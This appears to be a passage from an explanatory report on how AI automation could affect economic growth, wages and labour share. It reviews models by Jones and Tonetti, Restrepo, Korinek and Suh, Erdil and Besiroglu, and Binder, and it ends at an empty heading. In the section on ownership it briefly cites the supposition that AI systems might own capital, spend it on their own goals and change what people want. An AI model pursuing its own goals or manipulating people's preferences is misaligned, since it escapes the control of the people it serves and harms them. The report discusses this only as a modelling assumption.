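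Inventors can also target the bottleneck, and the cost disease gives them a strong reason to do so, because a machine that can do human work becomes more valuable as that work grows scarcer relative to everything else. In the economy of 100 workers with ten times as much office work, a further 10% increase in office work would raise output by 0.8%, while a 10% increase in physical work would raise it by 9%.

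But a large reward doesn't make the problem easy. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since a famous robot race in 2005, even though the market for them is huge. AI that speeds up research may shorten such delays, but real-world trials would still take time.

Finally, σ may rise over time. If plumbers become very expensive, builders might fit bathrooms in standard modules that a robot can replace whole, so households need fewer repairs by hand. Buyers can also switch to products that require less of the scarce work. Jones and Tonetti point out that when firms can move tasks from people to machines, capital replaces labour more easily than σ alone implies, so the economy can become more flexible even if σ between tasks stays the same.

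Small changes in σ have large effects on output. If tasks with 90% of spending become free and nobody changes jobs, output rises 10-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1,000-fold if it is 0.75. Existing estimates of σ come from gradual changes in economies where people did much of the work, so they are unreliable for an economy where people do only a tenth of it. They are more reliable for the next few years, when firms will still have most of their current products, buildings and staff.

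## What past automation suggests about the speed of the gains

The CES formulas compare an economy before and after machines take over some of its tasks, but they don't measure how long the change might take. To estimate that, economists look at how fast earlier machines took over work and what happened to growth as they did.

### Computers and steady growth

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through the arrival of electric power, the car, antibiotics and the internet. Charles Jones points out that the computing power on a desk today is roughly 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of one of his articles. Average growth stayed near 2% despite that increase, though someone who had foreseen it in 1970 might have expected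 growth to speed up sharply.

Frey (2026) notes in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that computers brought a short burst of productivity growth in the United States. Output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and then growth slowed again. He doubts that AI will match even that. In the last quarter of 2025, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8%, but a measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder rose only 0.2% over the year.

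Growth has held steady at 2%, but Jones suggests that it might have slowed without inventions. If so, AI may only keep it at 2% for a while longer. Another explanation is the cost disease. As computers became cheaper, making them faster at the tasks they already did was worth less and less, so machines had to take over new tasks for growth to continue.

### Measuring seventy years of automation

Jones and Christopher Tonetti have tried to measure how much growth came from machines taking over tasks. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they warn that its numbers may change again. They use official statistics on output, labour, capital and incomes for American private business from 1950 to 2023, and also cover agriculture from 1950 and four industries from 1987. These statistics don't show whether a person or a machine did each task, so Jones and Tonetti had to estimate that separately.

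Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. For each sector, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950, such as fitting windscreens in a car factory. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, an average decline of about 1.7% a year, which they call the automation rate.

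The 81% seems high because the list of tasks is fixed, so a new activity, such as typing figures into a spreadsheet, counts as a new way to do an old task.

The paper also has to assume that the tasks firms automate next use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks they leave to people. It defends this with Moravec's paradox, since tasks that take people many hours may well be easy for machines. The assumption is plausible, but firms automate some tasks because doing so is easy, even if those tasks use little labour. An office might automate its address labels long before any task that fills much of the week. If such cases are typical, automation explains less of past growth than the paper finds.

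The calculation for private business starts from the productivity of labour, which grew by 2.3% a year after an adjustment for labour's share of income. Automation raises this figure because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. If σ is 0.3, the effect is 1.7% ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. That leaves roughly −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and every other kind of improvement combined. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2% a year, so nearly all of its growth must have come from machines improving faster than people:

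TFP growth = people's and other improvement + capital share × machines' lead over people

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Machines therefore improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each did. The lead was at least 3 points in every sector that Jones and Tonetti studied, and 9.5 points in the computer industry. People barely improved by this measure, but the official statistics had already removed the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti also argue that a graduate today would probably be little better than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

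The weakest part is the estimate from Deep Research. If the true automation rate is half what the tool reported, the lead in private business could be as small as 0.1 points. In January, Jones and Tonetti called this estimate the "weak link" in their results, and they plan to repeat it many times to find its margin of error. That would reveal random errors, but not whether the model generally exaggerates how much machines do.

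### Growth without new automation after 1950

When a firm moves a task from a person to a machine, it may gain almost nothing at first. Suppose a person does a task for $20 and the machine's cost has just fallen from $21 to $20. Switching saves the firm nothing, so it doesn't raise productivity. The gain comes later, when the machine's cost falls to $10 while the person's stays the same or rises.

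To estimate these later gains, Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines kept improving at their actual pace after 1950 but never took over another task. Total factor productivity (TFP) would then have grown about 1 percentage point a year more slowly, eliminating 87% of its growth in private business up to 2023. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, and those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing, instead of the actual 42%.

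Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, puts automation's contribution at "around half". That figure is for all economic growth, including growth from added capital, so automation could still account for a much larger share of TFP growth.

Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed 57% of later TFP growth in car manufacturing, half in retail and software, and 20% in the computer industry. These figures are smaller partly because the losses had only thirty years to build up. The exercise shows how important new automation was, but it isn't a realistic alternative history, because firms would have spent their research money differently if they could use better machines on only a third of tasks.

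### From automation to ideas and back

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas that make machines better. Firms then move more tasks to machines, output rises, and research gets more money. Automation also makes research more productive, because research draws on the same output as everything else. But ideas get harder to find, which works against this loop. In the model, once the stock of ideas has doubled, keeping ideas growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research.

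In one set of simulations, Jones and Tonetti treat AI as a continuation of past automation, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in private business. Economic growth then rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. The growth paths look the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them.

The other set assumes that AI is a break with the past and that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Actual income can't be infinite, so this result means only that growth accelerates beyond the point where the model is useful.

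The fast path starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year. The American economy grew faster than that in 2021, as it recovered from the pandemic, but has not kept up that pace. The 2060 date for runaway growth is therefore better understood as about forty years after machines everywhere start improving at the computer industry's pace. If that happened in 2030, runaway growth would come around 2070.

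The results have changed noticeably within a year. This table compares the January and March versions with simulations that Jones presented in May. Extra income is income above what the economy would produce if it kept growing at its initial rate.

| Version | Machines' yearly lead | Extra income by 2040, slow path | Extra income by 2060, slow path | Growth in 2040, fast path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
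| January 2026 | at least 5 points | 4% | 19% | no fast path |
| March 2026 | at least 3 points | 3% | 13% | just under 10% |
| May 2026 | – | 4% | 15% | 13% |

The slow path has hardly changed, while projected growth in 2040 on the fast path rose by about a third in two months. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a newer version as a working paper, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), on 23 November. Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic since 30 June, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of his article on AI and the economy. The results from January to May predate that job.

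Other economists expect growth between the two paths. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas call growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They are very optimistic about AI's abilities, so their doubts are about how those abilities turn into output. They add that even Anthropic's economic scenarios reach double-digit growth only in the most extreme case.

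### How well economists know σ

The fall in computers' share of income, described earlier, is good evidence that σ is below 1. If σ were above 1, the share would have risen as computers got cheaper and took over more tasks.

The statistical estimates that give an upper limit for σ are also below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and co-authors' review of many studies, which has a mean estimate of 0.3. Young finds 0.4–0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5–0.7. The study of programmers on GitHub used quite different data and found a σ of 0.25 between stages of the programmers' work.

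The accounting also makes a σ of 0.5 hard to accept. With the automation rate that Deep Research estimated, a σ of 0.5 implies that people's skill at their tasks and all other sources of productivity together declined by 0.9% a year for seventy years. Either σ is lower than 0.5 or machines took over tasks more slowly than Deep Research estimated.

Jones and Tonetti seem to have lowered σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 0.2 since March. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) quotes two results from their recent work. If machines become ten times better at tasks worth 1% of GDP, output rises by less than 1%. If they become ten times worse, output immediately falls by 68%. The CES formula gives a 68% fall if σ is 0.2 and a 39% fall if it is 0.3.

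Trouble with 1% of the economy could plausibly cut output by two thirds only for a very short time, before anyone finds a way around the problem. In one of Neely's own examples, the system that calculates the weight and balance of Delta's aircraft failed on the Sunday before Thanksgiving. The airline delayed more than 1,000 flights, but crews kept working with manual methods. Firms can find more ways around a bottleneck in decades than in a day, so σ is probably higher over the longer period. A model that uses the same low value for both periods may exaggerate how long bottlenecks last.

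### How much the dates depend on σ

In the simulations, σ affects the dates through the strength of the loop between automation and ideas, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If total output is 1% higher, the additional research eventually raises income per person by Φ%. That pays for more research, and so on. If Φ is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and growth settles at a steady rate. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. They approximate it as

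Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ initial growth of output

They assume that people improve by 0.5% a year and that output initially grows by 3%. The automation rate is 1.7% on the slow path and 4% on the fast one. Putting other values of σ into the formula gives:

| σ | Φ, slow path | Φ, fast path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
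| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

On the slow path, Φ reaches 1 when σ is about 0.32. Nobody can measure σ precisely enough to tell 0.30 from 0.34, so the model leaves open whether growth would eventually run away. This uncertainty matters little for the coming decades. In the full model, Φ is 0.95 on the slow path and growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but it reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

On the fast path, Φ is above 1 whatever the value of σ, so σ affects only how soon growth runs away. In a simplified case where the automation rate stayed at 4% and capital's share of income didn't change, income per person would grow by about 4.9% a year with a σ of 0.1 and 8.5% with a σ of 0.5. A tenfold rise would take about 47 years with the lower σ and 27 years with the higher one.

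The automation rate matters at least as much as σ. If it stayed at 1.7%, the share of tasks that people do would fall from 19% to 5% around 2100. At 4%, the share would reach 5% in the mid-2050s. Other inputs can also outweigh σ. The blog Bayesian Investor gives a σ of 0.2 for the version of the paper in which fast growth reaches 13% by 2040. A lower σ alone should have slowed the fast path, but projected growth for 2040 was higher than in the March version.

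### What AI could change in the model

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the paper as a measure of past automation but objects that nothing in its model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all of its parts. The model's parameters come from decades in which machines could do only particular tasks, so they may not hold for AI that learns many kinds of work. He addressed the January version, but most of his points also apply to the later ones.

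In the model, every new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task. Coey expects firms to aim their research at the bottlenecks instead, because the rewards are largest there. They probably will, but inventors had the same incentive after 1950, and the 1.7% already includes whatever they achieved. The objection is strong only if AI makes it easier than before to direct research at a chosen problem.

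The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. Coey adds that AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make new ideas easier to find. If doubling the stock of ideas meant that four times as much research was needed to keep it growing at the same rate, instead of eight times as much, Φ on the slow path would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually become explosive. But the effect on output would build up gradually, because the ideas would still have to lead to better machines and firms would have to buy those machines.

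Another assumption is that each task goes entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. Coey points out that many people work on tasks together with AI, which could make them better at the tasks that hold output back. If people improved at the tasks they kept by 1.5% a year instead of 0.5%, Φ on the slow path would rise to about 1.3.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers as a separate input that firms could increase by investing in AI. The model already has machines that firms can build in any number and that fully replace people at a task. Digital workers would therefore make little difference unless they could do the tasks that other machines do badly. In that case the difference would be large, because firms could automate many of the remaining tasks at once.

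The blog Bayesian Investor expects this to happen. It predicts that robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they expect people to do for several more decades, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires. It also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

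σ could still matter once the weak links are no longer human labour, contrary to the blog's claim. If energy became the bottleneck, for example, σ would determine how much output the economy could get from a limited supply of it. But that bottleneck might not last as long as one in human labour, because robots can build power stations but can't add to the number of human workers.

Of all these changes, digital workers combined with capable robots would bring the gains forward the most. If within ten years they took over half of the tasks people still do, the automation rate would be about 7% a year, four times its past average. With a σ of 0.3 and a steady capital share, income per person would grow by roughly 10% a year during that decade, if firms could build enough robots and data centres. Self-improving AI could make such workers available sooner, but it would add much less to output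 if people still had to do the physical work.

Neither critic has built a model with these features, and Coey admits that suggesting them is much easier than building one. Researchers could test part of the disagreement if they had a better way to measure the share of tasks that people do than asking a chatbot to estimate it. If AI doesn't follow the pattern of past automation, that share should start to fall much faster than 1.7% a year, probably in office work first.

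## Output, wages and growth once every essential task is automated

In most of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people keep some essential tasks for decades, and those tasks hold back everything else. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, has modelled what happens after machines can do every essential task.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, feeding people, science and national security. Output can't grow for ever unless the amount of this work also grows or its value rises without limit. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

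The model assumes that AGI exists, meaning that some finite amount of compute can do each kind of work. It also assumes that compute, which here includes the energy and machines for physical work, grows without limit. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all bottleneck work, meaning the essential tasks. If only people did an essential task while machines did more and more of everything else, that task would become valuable enough to automate, however much compute it took. Supplementary work may never become that valuable, so people may keep doing it.

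In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers and two essential tasks, office work and physical work. Output is the square root of the product of the two, and one unit of compute can replace one worker at any task machines can do.

| Compute | Tasks machines can do | Output | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 900 | office | 300 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 900 | both | 500 | 0.5 | 10% |
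| 9,000 | office | 949 | 4.7 | 50% |
| 9,000 | both | 4,550 | 0.5 | 1% |

While only people can do physical work, output depends on compute multiplied by labour, so more compute makes every worker more valuable. Once machines can do both tasks, a worker contributes exactly what one more unit of compute would. Only the total matters, and output becomes a sum:

output = A × (compute + labour measured in compute)

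A, the output from one unit of compute, is 0.5 here. Restrepo shows that output takes this form whatever the original production function, as long as doubling all inputs doubles output. Supplementary work that people still do adds a limited amount to output. He converts a worker into units of compute using the task at which replacing them would take the most compute.

This sets a limit on labour's share of income:

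labour share ≤ labour in compute ÷ (compute + labour in compute)

If labour is worth 100 units of compute and there are 900 units of compute, workers get at most 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10%, of total income. With 9,000 units they get at most about 1%. They may get less, because people who do supplementary work earn less than the value of the compute it would take to replace them. If they earned more, firms would automate their work.

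The model doesn't predict when any of this will happen. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can do about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, so all existing computers have the computing power of between a thousand and a million brains. To match the world's population, compute would have to grow at least a few thousand times. Less growth would be needed if AI can do a job with less computation than a brain uses, as it already does in arithmetic.

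### What comparative advantage implies about wages

Restrepo's result is consistent with comparative advantage, even though machines do some essential tasks that people do relatively better. A fixed number of people can't do enough of an essential task for an economy that has grown a thousandfold, so machines have to do it as well. Restrepo points out that in David Ricardo's theory, only one of two trading countries has to specialise. A country that is big enough produces both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

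Suppose AI needs 2 units of compute to do the bookkeeping a person does in an hour and 10 units to do an hour's work moving hospital patients, and each unit could otherwise produce goods worth $1. A person can earn the most as a hospital porter, at $10 an hour, because that is the value of the compute they save. If the amount of compute grows a thousandfold and each unit still produces $1, the porter still saves 10 units an hour and still earns $10. If better software then cuts the compute for an hour of portering to 1 unit, the person's best option is bookkeeping, at $2 an hour. Comparative advantage explains why there is always a job for the person and which job it is, but it doesn't make pay rise with output.

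Jan Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, adds that the comparative advantage argument usually assumes a worker can't do two things at once. An AI's owner can start another copy to do the second task, so the AI's time costs only as much as running that copy. He argues that wages could fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage without contradicting the theory. In practice, employers would stop hiring well before that, because training and supervising someone also costs money. For example, firms don't employ five-year-olds, even though five-year-olds have a comparative advantage in something.

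### Whether wages would fall below subsistence

Restrepo finds that total wages with AGI would be at least as high as before it, because workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, if they could produce more there than they earn outside, someone would already have set up such a zone.

"Before" here means an economy with no compute. In the table above, workers end up with 0.5, the same as with no machines, but only a third of what they earned when machines could do only the office work. In Restrepo's model, a group of workers' pay also drops at once when new software automates the last task they could move to, because their pay had depended on their scarcity. If the software exists but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, and total wages rise throughout the transition.

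Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects a worse outcome for wages, because production also needs things that are hard to multiply. The small economy from the start of the report illustrates this, with its 100 workers and output of K^0.4 × L^0.6 (times a constant). If 900 AI workers join the 100 people and other capital stays the same, output rises from 100 to about 400, but the wage falls from 0.60 to 0.24. If buildings, roads and machines also increase tenfold, output reaches 1,000 and the wage returns to 0.60. Barnett thinks AI workers may multiply faster than such capital, since the world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project.

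In the long run, Barnett worries more about land and energy. Suppose a tenth of income goes to landowners, and labour and other capital both grow tenfold on the same land. The wage then falls by 21%, unless better technology makes everything at least 26% more productive. Barnett expects technology to improve fast enough to offset this for many years but not for ever, because even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, wages could fall to the cost of running an AI worker, which may be less than a person needs for food. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125.

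Restrepo's argument assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce inputs. He accepts that it fails if production needs other finite resources, because people in the zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for land. The total of wages and land rents would still rise, but that doesn't help a worker who rents a home. He expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too, which would limit the harm to workers.

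Slow-growing capital seems a more likely cause of a wage collapse in the next few decades than scarce land. If land's share of income stayed fixed at a tenth, labour and capital would both have to grow a thousandfold to halve the wage. The wage would fall sooner if other inputs were poor substitutes for land, because land's share of income would then rise.

Low wages wouldn't have to mean poverty. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, calculate that if GDP rose tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the US government could pay every adult American over $150,000 a year. They expect governments to share the gains because rich countries have spent a growing part of GDP on welfare for a century. However, governments depended on their citizens' work during that century, so the trend may not continue under full automation.

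### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh find that wages can collapse before machines can do everything. In their model, labour is scarce only if

capital ÷ labour > automated share of tasks ÷ remaining share

Capital and labour are measured in units that do the same amount of work. If machines can do 90% of tasks, labour is scarce only when there are more than 9 units of capital for each unit of labour, and at 99% the threshold rises to 99 units. With less capital than that, there aren't enough machines to do every task they could do, so people do some of those tasks too and earn no more than the machines.

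They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | about 2% a year | rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | complete in 20 years | eventually 18% | rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | complete in 5 years | eventually 18% | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | fast at first, then slow | uneven | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

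With their starting values, wages after the collapse are about 64% lower than at the start. Workers then earn what they would with no machines, which is consistent with Restrepo's result.

The bout-of-automation scenario is useful if AI does most office work long before robots can do physical work. In it, wages recover because investment continues while automation slows, which makes workers scarce relative to capital again.

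Korinek and Suh also add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The fixed resource makes each further investment less worthwhile, so capital can't keep up with automation. This version leaves out improvements in technology. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research, wages and the returns to capital both rise.

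### Three routes to explosive growth

In Restrepo's model, output grows as fast as compute, or about a third faster if machines also do research and ideas keep getting harder to find at the usual estimated rate. Growth doesn't explode, because the model takes the growth of compute as given. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, instead let the extra output pay for more AI workers. They define explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. They wrote the review before co-founding Mechanize, and revised it in 2024.

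Their strongest argument for accelerating growth is that AI workers produce ideas, and those ideas make it possible to build more AI workers. Suppose an economy doubles all its machines and AI workers. This directly raises output by a factor of 2^d, where d measures how strongly output responds to the increase. The extra research also improves technology by a factor of about 2^0.32, according to an estimate from American data. Output therefore more than doubles if d + 0.32 is above 1, so growth accelerates as long as d is above 0.68. Since d would be 1 with no fixed inputs, growth could accelerate even if land and other fixed inputs held production back considerably.

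The second argument is that, even without new ideas, an economy can grow explosively just by building more AI workers, if they are cheap enough. An economy that invests a fifth of its output can grow by 30% only if replacing each worker costs about $15,000 or less. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the actual cost was also about $15,000, assuming the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second. With 10¹⁶ operations, the cost would be $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Cheaper chips would help, but the amount of computation needed to replace a worker is so uncertain that this argument shows only that explosive growth is possible.

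The third argument concerns a one-time jump in output, such as the hundredfold rise calculated earlier for a σ of 0.5 when machines take over 90% of tasks and people move to the rest. That rise amounts to growth of about 30% a year if it is spread over 17 years, or 12% a year over 40 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But they put the chance of explosive growth this century, if AGI arrives, at about even, because several of the counterarguments might be partly right.

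One of the better counterarguments is that some tasks will take far longer to automate than others, which would spread the gains over many decades. One estimate was that the longest plausible delay is about 30 to 40 years. For work on computers, this objection has become weaker since 2024, because the length of software tasks AI can do has been growing faster. For the whole economy, Jones and Tonetti's estimate that the share of tasks left to people fell by only 1.7% a year gives the objection some support.

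Another objection is that AI may be too unreliable to work without supervision. If people had to keep a quarter of tasks and σ were a third, full use of AI elsewhere would raise output only eightfold. This objection has become stronger. Erdil and Besiroglu cited a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.2 to 0.3. With a σ of 0.2, output would rise less than sixfold, or about 19% a year if the rise took a decade. Catalini and colleagues also give a reason to expect that checking AI's work will stay expensive.

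The argument that regulation could cause delay has become stronger. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government temporarily put export controls on it. The controls didn't stop development, and Anthropic has since released a stronger version. Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that governments could hold back such a profitable technology everywhere for decades, and nothing since has tested that view.

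Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) reviews the literature and finds that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth and reduce the labour share. The case for faster growth therefore doesn't rest only on AI research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls the review useful as a thought experiment but limited in its method. A fair worry is that the review applies models of slow growth to an economy unlike any that economists have observed.

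### From AGI to robots

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that AGI would bring capable robots with it. An AI that could do every remote job would need the spatial reasoning and real-time control that animation and mechanical engineering require. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later began using them to perform surgery. Operating a machine from another room is a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could operate these machines too.

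This is a good argument that control has been a bigger obstacle than hardware, but it doesn't show that robots would be fast and cheap enough for ordinary work. Firms used remote control only where a person couldn't be present, partly because they still had to pay the operator, but perhaps also because the machines were clumsy. An AI that does most office jobs well may also still be far from doing all remote jobs.

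If the robots work, they could pay for themselves quickly. Binder assumes a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. It would do work worth about $260,000 a year and recover its cost in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a price of $100,000 and gets a return of 200% a year, which would recover the cost in under six months. Such returns would shrink as robots multiplied and the price of their work fell.

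### How fast a robot economy could double

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Binder calculates how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. He uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment and buildings each one needs. Every industry has to satisfy

output = materials used by other industries + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital needed

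Binder then looks for the mix of industries that allows the highest growth rate when nobody consumes anything and all industries grow together. He adds robots and data centres to the capital each industry needs, but assumes no other new technology. The table shows the doubling time as he adds each complication to the ones before.

| Assumption added | Plants run as now | Plants run around the clock |
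|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and compute cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Buildings and equipment take time to deliver | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume about half of what could be reinvested | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Today's economy grows much more slowly because building factories is pointless without workers to staff them. Once factories can produce their own workers, that limit disappears. The result also holds outside the United States. A coarser calculation for 18 rich countries gives an average doubling time of 1.3 years, leaving out two with unreliable data.

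These figures are for physical output, not GDP. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%. Most of this economy's production would go toward expanding it, so its growth wouldn't measure how much better off people were.

Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for this. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026), Binder models the change while keeping people's consumption at least at its current level. Under his most plausible assumptions, energy production first doubles after about 4 to 5 years. If half of output goes to investment and new capital takes six months to come into use, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years.

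Growth could be faster if firms changed their production methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026) estimates doubling times of four to eight months when robots make labour cheap. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, and cheap labour could make its methods attractive again. The growth estimate is more speculative because Binder could compare only 97 of the 398 industries across the decades. Construction time also matters more when growth is this fast. If the economy doubles every six months, a factory that takes a year to build ties up materials that could have quadrupled in the meantime.

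### Energy, materials and construction time

Oil is the resource most likely to run short. Binder estimates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of it. If nothing else changed, switching to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 years to 1.5, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4.

Metals matter less, because mining copper and similar metals is such a small part of the economy that growth would fall by only about 5% if mining needed 20 times as much capital. Each doubling of the capital stock requires miners to extract about as much copper as people have ever mined, from ever poorer ore. If the economy grew to ten times its current size, the remaining copper ore would be close to the point where extraction takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Builders would then have to replace copper with aluminium,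 which is abundant and already carries most long-distance power.

Construction time slows growth but does not stop it. If each part of a new building sat unused for two years on average, the doubling time would rise from 0.9 to about 1.4 years. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder's fastest estimates also leave out the time needed to get permits.

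The more serious physical limits are space and sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu note that built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. They rightly conclude that this leaves room for explosive growth, but if land and energy use doubled every year along with output, industry would cover all the habitable land in about six years and use all the sunlight in about ten. More efficient technology would delay both limits. Still, the faster the robot economy grows, the sooner the land scarcity that Barnett expects would start to push wages down.

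### If some physical work stays human

All of this assumes that machines can do every essential physical task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) relaxes that assumption. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, the people who do it keep a fixed share of income forever, however much compute there is. If the task is only expensive to automate, they keep that share for a long time. In Bara's example, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years, and labour gets half of all income in between.

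The 92-year figure depends on compute growing by only 22% a year. If compute doubled every year, the same task would take about 27 years. The half share also depends on assuming that σ between cognitive and physical work is 1. If σ is below 1, as most estimates suggest, the share going to people in physical work would rise towards 100% as cognitive work became abundant.

Binder replies that if only one task in 20 still needs people, workers from the other 19 can move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That is only a little over four doublings, and it requires almost everyone to be able to learn the remaining task. He expects engineers to have automated that task by then, which is plausible but isn't part of his calculation.

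### Who owns the machines and who buys the output

A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* asks who would buy all this output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. One reply in the comments is that the economy would be more like a game in which a player builds ever larger automated factories on an alien planet. Factories can buy from one another for a long time without extra demand from households, as long as somebody wants them to keep growing.

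Kulveit's main objection is that economists rarely ask who that somebody is. Models of life after AGI usually assume that people own the capital, that states protect their property, that people's preferences stay much as they are, and that only people consume. Any of these assumptions could fail. Property is often just a database record that a government chooses to enforce. If AI systems owned capital and spent it on their own goals, their spending would count as consumption. They might also be able to change what people want, much as parents can change what a five-year-old wants. Kulveit calculates that an analysis relying on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, holds in only 0.6% of possible futures.

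The 0.6% figure exaggerates the problem because it is calculated as if the assumptions were independent and one wrong assumption would invalidate every result. A government strong enough to protect property, for example, could probably also protect people from manipulation. Some assumptions also matter more for some results than for others. Binder's doubling times depend on steel, electricity and machine tools, and would be much the same whoever owned the factories. But claims about who benefits depend heavily on ownership. Restrepo's model implies that nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, so the hope that people would live well without wages depends on their owning compute or being able to tax those who do. Binder warns that governments that no longer need workers, taxpayers or soldiers could ignore their citizens, as some oil-rich states already do.

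## Demand for work done by people

Buyers value some work partly because a person does it, and no machine can supply the same thing, however capable it is. Most models of full automation leave this out and assume that buyers don't care whether a person or a machine does the work. Even in Restrepo's model, people keep doing supplementary work only because replacing them isn't worth the compute.

### Goods that include a person by definition

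In a Forethought essay on labour as a luxury, the economist Philip Trammell calls goods such as live concerts "human-intrinsic" because they include human performers by definition. He points out that people spend more on watching people play chess than on watching computers play it. Susskind's *What will remain for people to do* adds tasks that people may keep for themselves on moral grounds, such as deciding whether a prisoner should go free.

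By definition, machines can't take over this work, but people may not pay much for it. According to Trammell, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP. Human-provided work can matter for the whole economy only if it includes many ordinary jobs, or if people buy much more of it as they get richer.

### Imas's argument from structural change

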